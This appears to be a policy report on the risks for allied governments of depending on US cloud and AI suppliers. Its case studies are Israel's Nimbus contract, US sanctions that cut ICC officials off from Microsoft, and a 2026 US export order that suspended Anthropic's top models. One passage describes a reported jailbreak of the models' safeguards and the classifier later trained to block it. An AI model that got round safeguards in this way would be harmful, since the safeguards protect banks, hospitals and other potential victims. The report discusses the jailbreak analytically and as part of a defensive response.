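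None of them quite denied that the clause exists. If Amazon's statement is accurate, either the company never accepted the clause or it has made no arrangements to honour it. An ally that copied the idea would face a serious weakness, because if no payment came, it could not tell whether there had been no order or the supplier had decided to obey American law. It could hardly sue over a missing payment without first learning of the order. A CLOUD Act agreement with the United States would probably be more useful, since it can allow a provider to notify the foreign government lawfully in some cases.

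### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft also wanted the Nimbus contract. According to The Wire, it lost partly because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions. Microsoft kept supplying the Israeli government and military under separate contracts, which later provided the best available evidence of how much the no-restriction clause matters.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit, Unit 8200, intercepts communications, and it stored and analysed millions of calls a day, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's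 report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review and pointed out that its standard terms prohibit such surveillance (Microsoft 2025).

On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, and added, "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer". No government had ordered the cut-off, so Microsoft's pledge to contest government shutdown orders in court would not have helped the unit.

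The review also shows that a supplier can enforce its terms without reading the customer's data. Smith wrote that Microsoft never opened the ministry's content and instead examined its own financial statements, emails and other business records. These showed that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Encryption would not have hidden the storage figures, because a supplier has to know how much storage to bill for.

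The immediate effect on Israel seems to have been small. An Israeli official told CNN that the decision had not harmed the military's operational capabilities, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. An official would probably say this anyway, but it is plausible, since Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions. In June 2026 it was still selling the ministry software, Azure and AI services such as translation. The unit also had an alternative to Microsoft. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

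In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Six recordings are evidence in the case. If the report is right, a private company's decision about an Israeli customer has caused difficulties for the US government, which had no part in that decision.

Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and said its factual findings had not changed. It will check national security customers more strictly before signing contracts and periodically review whether they comply with its acceptable use policy, particularly in conflict zones or when political circumstances change. Ynet reports that these measures apply worldwide. An allied defence ministry that buys on standard terms may therefore be more exposed to this kind of cut-off than before.

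The inquiry also examined a question that bears on local control: whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli military, according to people familiar with the matter. Several of those managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026 amid violations of the company's ethics code. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

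This somewhat supports the hope that European staff at an American cloud would side with their own state in a dispute. But it also shows that the parent company is likely to replace managers and tighten supervision once it notices.

### Google and Amazon under the same pressure

Google and Amazon have faced much the same criticism as Microsoft. Employees have protested against Nimbus since 2021. A UN commission of inquiry and many human rights organisations have called Israel's conduct in Gaza genocide, which Israel denies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote to both companies in late 2024. It says Amazon ignored its letters, Google kept promising an answer, and neither had taken meaningful action more than a year and a half later.

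The Guardian reported new allegations in November 2026 that the Israeli military had put 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians on Amazon's servers early in the war to use the company's facial recognition service, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. AWS replied that it has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. This is a rather weak explanation for not acting, since Microsoft investigated without looking at any content.

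EFF argues that Microsoft's example shows other cloud companies cannot claim that meaningful action is impossible. It is possible, but if the leaked terms are accurate, Google and Amazon would have to pay heavily to do what Microsoft did at little cost. The contract seems to be working as Israel intended, though the two companies might not have acted even without it.

### What the contract cannot bind

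A supplier can promise not to cut off a customer by choice, but it cannot promise that its government will let it continue the service. American sanctions orders typically apply "notwithstanding any contract" signed before them, and a person who wilfully violates one can go to prison for up to 20 years. If Washington told Amazon to stop serving an Israeli agency, Amazon would almost certainly stop and dispute the Nimbus penalties afterwards.

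Israel would then have the data centres on its territory and could perhaps seize them. But none of the reported terms gives it a copy of the source code, or a trained local operator with the right to run the software, as S3NS has in France. Nimbus therefore does well at keeping data in Israel and protecting against a supplier's own decision to stop service, but it provides much less local control or protection against an American cut-off order.

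### Why Israel could get these terms

The money was useful to Google and Amazon but can't fully explain why they accepted Israel's terms. The $1.2 billion contract averages about $170 million a year over seven years, shared between two companies, and AWS alone had sales of about $108 billion in 2024. Germany's federal government spent a similar amount to that yearly figure on Microsoft in 2023 without getting anything like the Nimbus terms.

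The timing probably mattered more, because Israel put most of its government's demand into one tender before it depended on any of the bidders. Microsoft and Oracle were also competing, so Israel could reject a company that disliked the conditions. A German ministry whose staff have used Office for decades cannot convincingly threaten to do the same. Both winners also had reasons besides the contract to stay on good terms with the Israeli government, since they employ many engineers in Israel and Amazon's Nitro chips came from an Israeli firm it bought in 2015.

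Google and Amazon may also have accepted the conditions because they didn't expect them to be tested. Israeli officials thought foreign legal challenges unlikely when they drafted the contract, and the companies may have agreed. A supplier will more readily promise never to cut off a customer when it doesn't expect to want to. After the past few years, suppliers' lawyers would probably be more careful if another government asked for the same clause.

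Other allies could gain some of this bargaining power by buying together and by negotiating before they move their systems. The EU as a whole is a far larger customer than Israel. But much of Israel's bargaining power in Nimbus came from competition between suppliers, and an ally dealing with a single American AGI project would have no rival bidder unless other countries' models were good enough.

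An ally joining a US-led AGI project would also be negotiating with the government that issues the cut-off orders. Unlike Amazon, Washington could promise not to issue them, but American courts have held since the 1920s that the government is generally not liable as a contractor when its own public and general acts, such as an embargo, obstruct a contract. A treaty would carry more political weight, but Congress can override it in domestic law.

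The no-restriction clause would be especially hard to obtain. The United States would have good reasons to limit what any member did with a very capable model, and it could train some of those limits into the model, so that it refused certain requests even while the service ran normally. An ally would have to negotiate over what the model refuses as well as who may switch it off.

Israel does not seem to think its contracts are enough. The Jerusalem Post reports that in November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres.

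## Sanctions and the International Criminal Court's Microsoft services

News outlets reported in spring 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) had lost his Microsoft email account because of American sanctions. The ICC, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Nearly all European countries are members, but the United States is not. The rest of the court kept its email, but European politicians have since cited the case as proof that the US government can make an American supplier cut them off.

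### How a sanction reaches a cloud company

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. He signs an executive order that sets out who may be sanctioned and what is forbidden. Officials can then add people and organisations to a list that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes. After that, Americans generally need a licence to supply them with anything, including services.

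The US government can list a person for sanctions without a judge's approval. The ICC order, reprinted in OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), requires no advance notice, on the ground that people given warning could move their money instantly. Like other sanctions orders, it overrides existing contracts. A listed person can petition OFAC or sue, but the sanctions normally stay in force in the meantime.

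Most sanctions orders bind an American company and its foreign branches but not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. The ICC order also binds the subsidiaries, so it applies directly to the Irish company that owns Microsoft's European data centres and would apply to Amazon's German companies too.

Only wilful violations can lead to prison, but civil penalties don't require intent and can reach the greater of roughly $380,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation. OFAC pursues fairly small cases. Its *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2026) describes a freight company that paid $175,015 after helping to import a machine from a listed supplier and taking six months to answer a subpoena fully. A cloud company that is unsure whether a sanction covers an account therefore has a good reason to close it.

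OFAC can issue licences that allow exceptions to a sanction. Its July 2025 rules let Americans supply a listed person with food, medicine and software updates for medical devices, but they contain no licence for email or cloud services. The 1977 act exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but a paid office account probably falls outside that exemption.

### How the prosecutor lost his email

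President Trump signed the ICC order on 6 February 2025. He objected to the court's arrest warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant, and to the court's inquiries into American personnel. The order listed only one person, the British prosecutor Karim Khan. Microsoft could keep the court as a customer but could not provide services "to, or for the benefit of" Khan. An account he used every day was arguably for his benefit, even though the court paid for it.

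On 15 May, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, that Khan had lost access to his email and that his bank accounts were frozen. According to De Martin (2025), whose *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* reproduces part of that report, court staff said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Two weeks earlier, Microsoft had pledged to contest any government order to suspend its European cloud.

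Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists.

The accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft suspended his account and said it had done so in consultation with the court. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, Microsoft argued that the ICC had moved Khan's email to Proton. Microsoft also told a committee of the British Parliament that the court had made the decision. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct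 US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised, asked the committee to correct the record, and returned to its earlier wording, which leaves open who made the decision.

Microsoft's denial that it suspended service to the court is probably accurate, but a supplier can disconnect one user without suspending the customer. The withdrawn testimony makes it more likely that Microsoft took an active part. But the court's own administrators may have closed the account to protect everyone else's service. That possibility should worry a government that relies on local control, because local staff who can run the whole system could still end up enforcing an American sanction against a colleague.

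### The judges

On 5 June 2025 the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges. Two had been involved in issuing the Israeli warrants, and two had approved an investigation into alleged American war crimes in Afghanistan (Roberts 2025, *US presidency*). This time Microsoft did not suspend the judges' email. It told the New York Times that it had changed its policy after Khan's disconnection. The order had not changed, so Microsoft seems to have had more room to interpret it than its handling of Khan suggested. Its legal reasoning is unclear.

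The judges mostly lost private services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled a hotel booking he had made in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge sanctioned on the same day, lost her credit cards. E-books she had bought disappeared from her device, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. She called these losses "small annoyances" that become paralysing when they all come at once, according to the Wikipedia article *Executive Order 14203*.

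A licence summarised by RegAlert (2025) gave companies a month to end their dealings with Guillou, Prost and two deputy prosecutors. Guillou said that some banks outside the United States also closed sanctioned people's accounts. The order did not directly bind those banks, but they use dollars and American payment networks and presumably did not want to risk losing access to either.

More listings followed in December 2025 and August 2026. *‘A Flagrant Attack’* (Sutherland, 2026) links the August listings to the State Department's declared aim of dismantling the court's jurisdiction. By October the United States had sanctioned 17 people and organisations under the order, according to a State Department fact sheet summarised in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Those sanctioned included the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane.

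### The move to openDesk and the sanctions on the whole court

In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs for email, documents, chat and video calls. A company owned by the German federal government manages openDesk. Anyone may run and modify the code, so no supplier can withdraw the right to use it.

The court had stopped using Microsoft's software by late September 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Replacing the office software took most of a year and was one of several preparations for further US sanctions. The court also made emergency arrangements for health insurance and banking, and paid staff months in advance in case its payroll failed. Nazhat Shameem Khan, one of the sanctioned deputy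 prosecutors, described the preparations as a "buffer".

On 9 October, two weeks after that report, the United States sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reported that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies and gave the companies six months to wind down their business with it. Licences that OFAC issued the same day make it less clear whether the court was cut off. One of them, General License 14, covers telecommunications and enterprise software. According to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), this licence has no end date and lets American IT companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's software.

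If that is right, the court could probably have stayed with Microsoft for the time being, even though its prosecutor had lost his email because of the much narrower 2025 sanction. Leaving was still prudent because OFAC reserves the right to exclude anyone from a licence, so the court's office software would have depended on the continued permission of a government that was trying to close the court down.

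A second licence allows the transactions needed to keep the court operating, but only for 180 days. The State Department said this period would give the court's member countries time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Those countries include most of America's allies, so Washington is using a deadline for cutting off services to pressure friendly governments. Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands objected in a joint statement.

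The sanctions still appear to be in force in December 2026, and the 180 days run out in early April 2027. Three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the underlying order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. American courts have offered some protection, but mainly to Americans. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates because it restricted their speech, an argument that a foreign ministry could not easily make about its email.

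The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called the EU's blocking statute the "nuclear option". If the EU extended the statute to the ICC sanctions, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary would be unable to obey both European and American law, because the statute would forbid it, as a European company, to comply with the sanctions, while the American order would bind it as a subsidiary of an American company.

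### Amsterdam Trade Bank and Nayara Energy

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of the Russian lender Alfa-Bank. The United States sanctioned it on 6 April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Suppliers and other banks then stopped dealing with it, and Microsoft cut off its email. The bank was solvent, but it could not make payments or reach its own records, and an Amsterdam court declared it bankrupt on 22 April. The Dutch deposit guarantee scheme had to compensate savers.

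On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara employees' email and Teams accounts because of the sanction. Nayara moved to the Indian email provider Rediff and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

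Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, before the court had ruled. The lawsuit probably helped, but Microsoft was also holding talks with the EU, so it is hard to say which mattered more. EU sanctions don't generally bind an American company that serves an Indian customer from outside Europe. Microsoft may have suspended the service because its Irish subsidiary was involved, or out of caution.

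### Would the cloud guarantees have helped?

Storing data locally would not have prevented any of these cut-offs, but it might have helped afterwards, because a Dutch court could more easily order a company to release a failed bank's records from a data centre in the Netherlands than from one in Virginia.

A European subsidiary would not have saved Khan's account either, since the ICC order explicitly includes subsidiaries. The order used against Amsterdam Trade Bank was narrower, and Microsoft's Irish company could perhaps have argued that it was not bound. But it would still have needed software and engineers from its parent, which was bound. For Nayara, a European subsidiary would have added a risk, because EU sanctions could then have applied to the supplier. A Japanese or British ministry that bought its cloud from a French operator to escape American orders would take on the same risk.

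A locally owned operator offers much more protection. If a Dutch company had run Microsoft's software for the ICC, as Delos does for German public bodies, it would have controlled the accounts, and the American ban would not have applied to it directly. Khan could probably have kept his email address. The United States might then have threatened the operator, because the order also allows it to sanction foreigners who provide services or technological support to a sanctioned person.

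Deutsche Telekom faced a similar risk after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018. Its German subsidiary cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. About half of the group's revenue came from the United States. The blocking statute did cover those sanctions, and in 2021 the EU's top court held that a cancellation made to comply with them could be void. But the court told the German courts to consider whether keeping the contracts would cause Telekom disproportionate losses.

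Amsterdam Trade Bank would probably have failed even with a local cloud, because it also needed other banks to handle its payments. A local operator would have served Nayara well, as Rediff did at short notice. However, email is much easier to replace than the software that runs a refinery.

In these cases, who could close an account mattered more than the software. A supplier can close an account in minutes, long before missing updates would do serious harm. The ICC now has the most robust arrangement of the three customers, because its office software can keep running without an American company's cooperation. The United States could still threaten whoever hosts or maintains that software. If that were the German state company behind openDesk, the United States would have to confront the German government as well.

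An ally in an AGI project would need terms that protect individual officials as well as the government. Otherwise the United States could sanction a minister or scientist and cut off their access to the system without breaking any promise to keep serving their country.

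## The June 2026 US order that took Anthropic's top models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two strongest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable stayed off for 19 days. The order covered every foreign government, including America's closest allies, whereas sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court name particular people and organisations. It also concerned the models themselves, which makes it the nearest precedent for a cut-off order in an AGI project.

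### From voluntary testing to a worldwide shutdown

Mythos's skill at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. From April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that used it to repair their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Companies could decline. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

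A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable was Mythos 5 with added safeguards that passed dangerous requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Officials had tested Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

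Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis summarises press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, then gave it a 90-minute ultimatum.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

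The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The letter so covered some of Anthropic's engineers in California. Most allied scientists sent to work in an AGI project's American offices would also be foreign persons.

Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check the nationality of everyone using them through shared cloud systems. Its other models kept working.

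### Who the trusted partners were

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, but not Fable, to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Chatham House also describes the whole group as American, so no allied government was in it.

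The exemption covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. A French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos, while France's cybersecurity agency could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so a listed organisation could still lose access.

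Some allies were close to getting Mythos before the order. Anthropic offered it to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) is inconsistent about whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access or was still discussing it. Semafor reports that Washington was concerned that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

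Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. The promise to report malicious activity should matter to allied governments, because Anthropic may mistake their security testers for attackers when it monitors their use of its models.

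Anthropic then said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos, including to international partners. But it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American organisations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The export controls had been lifted by then, but Britain still did not have the access it had before they were imposed.

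### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited its next model without receiving a licensing order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It described the limit as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a process for later releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. It is unclear whether any of the partners were foreign.

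This would be harder for an ally to guard against than Lutnick's letter. A promise like Microsoft's, to contest shutdown orders in court, doesn't help when a company agrees to a request, because there is no order to challenge. A customer that has never had the model also hasn't lost a service it was paying for. Only a term that sets how soon an ally gets new models would help.

### The legal basis for the order

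Lutnick cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

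In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found a factual basis for that worry in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters do not restrict sales to anyone else. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the Anthropic order and were not legally required to.

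The bigger legal difficulty is that Anthropic's foreign customers did not receive the models. When someone in Lyon asked Fable a question, the answer came over the internet and the weights stayed on the supplier's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, provided the supplier transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

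The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might defend its new position. The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, giving access to the model might amount to handing over the technology. The essay replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good answer under the existing rules, but it is less convincing as a reason for Congress to leave them unchanged, because AI companies already complain that Chinese laboratories copy their models through distillation.

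The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power in June. The bill's progress since then is unclear.

A chip rule that took effect on 19 November deals with remote access differently. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Because the licence is for the chips, which are physical goods, the rule does not settle whether using a model from abroad is an export. But a data centre in an allied country might need American permission if Chinese companies rent its machines.

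Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so Legion had to show that Commerce had broken the statute or the constitution, which is harder than showing that it had made a poor decision.

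Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick had reserved the right to impose such an order again, and American courts are wary of letting a defendant end a case by stopping conduct it may resume. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

The models went offline in June despite these doubts about the law. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, because the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An ally that relied on its supplier to win in court would have been without the models while the case was under way.

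### What happened in European data centres

AWS had offered Fable since 9 June from its Virginia and Stockholm regions. To use it, customers had to let Anthropic keep their requests and the answers for 30 days, and AWS warned them that this data would leave AWS's security boundary. Customers who chose Stockholm had therefore given up part of their data residency before the order arrived.

On the night of the order, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Choosing a Swedish data centre therefore did not protect a customer's access. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, concluded that month in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting data and computing in France might give the country some leverage in negotiations but would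 not stop Washington from cutting off an American service.

The episode did not test the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, because it is not on the list of regions offering Fable. Its separate staff and accounts would have helped little if the model had run on Anthropic's or Amazon's servers elsewhere. If AWS had placed the weights in Brandenburg, the German subsidiary running them would have been a foreign person under the order because it is incorporated in Europe, though that incorporation may help against a disclosure order.

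European customers still have weaker data residency for Fable than American customers do. AWS's current documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, shows that customers in the United States and Canada can keep their requests within those two countries. AWS's European regions offer only worldwide routing, so AWS may process a Frankfurt request outside Europe.

The practical harm in June was probably modest, because Fable had been public for only three days and Opus 4.8 remained available. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a cut-off can happen than of how much damage one would do.

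### Would weights held by an ally have escaped the order?

Microsoft and Google already let some customers run AI models on machines disconnected from the supplier, so an ally might think that possession solves the problem. Take a Dutch company that had lawfully received a copy of Fable's weights the day before Lutnick's letter and ran them in Amsterdam. (No such copy is known to have existed.)

The letter required a licence for future exports, so it would not have made the earlier delivery unlawful. The company could probably have kept using Fable for its own work. US rules define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, and neither would have changed.

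Doing anything else with the copy would have been riskier, because American technology generally remains subject to US export rules wherever it is. The rules that the order invoked, as listed by HEAL Security, cover sending the model from one foreign country to another and passing it on within one country. The Dutch company would have needed a licence to put a backup in Germany or to give the copy to another Dutch firm. It might also have needed one to let a French engineer in Amsterdam inspect the weights, since the rules can treat this as a shipment to France.

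Under the three older opinions, the company could have kept serving Dutch ministries without a licence, because a ministry that sends questions to a machine in Amsterdam receives no technology. Commerce assumed in June that giving a foreigner access is itself a controlled transfer. If that is right, the company would have needed permission for each new ministry and perhaps for its existing ones.

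Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic, so Commerce would have had to notify the Dutch company separately or publish a general rule. The company might have refused to comply, but Washington could then have banned American firms from supplying it with chips and software. The Dutch government would at least have had time to intervene, whereas Anthropic's customers learned of the order when the models stopped working.

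Holding the weights would therefore probably have kept Fable running in Amsterdam, but American law would still have applied. The Harvard essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, so Commerce has a firmer legal claim over a copy of the weights than over answers sent across the internet. An ally could also need a licence to receive the copy, and Commerce can revise or revoke export licences without notice. Revoking one would not erase the weights, but would stop new versions from arriving.

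All this assumes that the Dutch company, and not Anthropic or AWS, controlled the machines.

An ally that wanted a usable copy would have to settle in advance who may use it, where it may go and whether the holder may repair it. A rule the Biden administration announced in January 2025 partly did this. It put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a broad exemption for companies based in 18 allied countries. The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, and Lutnick's letter had no such exemption.

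### The security case for the order

Anthropic itself thought Mythos too dangerous for general release. If any Fable customer could unlock the same abilities with a cleverly worded request, criminals and foreign intelligence services could use them against banks and hospitals. Officials who believed this had happened had good reason to act before consulting allies, because delay would have given attackers more time.

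Christakis argues that Europeans misread the order as a kill switch aimed at them. By his account, the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, but had no law that clearly let it stop Americans from using an American product. Export controls were the strongest tool immediately available, and they apply only to foreigners. The models still went offline worldwide, including for Americans. He adds that European authorities, who have long called for limits on dangerous AI, would have faced pressure to act similarly if they had received the same warning.

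This explanation is mostly persuasive for the first two weeks, but it fits the last four days less well, because on 26 June the government restored access to Mythos only for Americans. Officials may have been able to vet American organisations faster, but the partners did not include the UK's AI Security Institute, which had already tested the model and which officials had had two weeks to consider.

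It is unclear how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders needed the models.

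Before Fable came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The pause therefore led to a fix, though Anthropic might have made the same one with the model still running. There is good evidence that officials were worried about a real kind of danger, but rather weak evidence that this jailbreak justified withdrawing two models worldwide.

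An ally would have lost access just as quickly if the order had been justified. An AGI project would probably have more emergencies of this kind, and in some, stopping the system would be right. An ally therefore could not sensibly demand that the United States never suspend the system. The ally could ask to see the evidence, to regain access when American agencies do, and to have a say in whether the danger has passed.

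### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked the US to exempt British nationals and companies. An American official said exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), which reposts a New York Post report. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites another source who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment, and officials who expected any relaxation to apply to all countries, as it later did for Fable.

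The refusal is significant because Britain had contributed to the models' safety. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have both models before their release. She would not discuss US actions on export controls. Britain's help with testing had earned it early access but did not protect it when Washington withdrew the models.

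Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron welcomed the American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist". He pressed the United States to share the technology, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

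Leaders and diplomats also discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Much of that discussion was with Lutnick, who was at the summit. Diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners might be countries or companies. The G7's joint statement promised closer coordination on AI and asked officials to study its effects on finance and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick named only American organisations as trusted partners.

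These governments mostly asked for their access to be restored. None appears to have publicly demanded a guarantee that they would not lose it again. The EU and several European governments could have bargained with their membership in Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs for AI. They joined in late June, while Washington was still restricting their access to the models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They don't seem to have made access a condition of joining.

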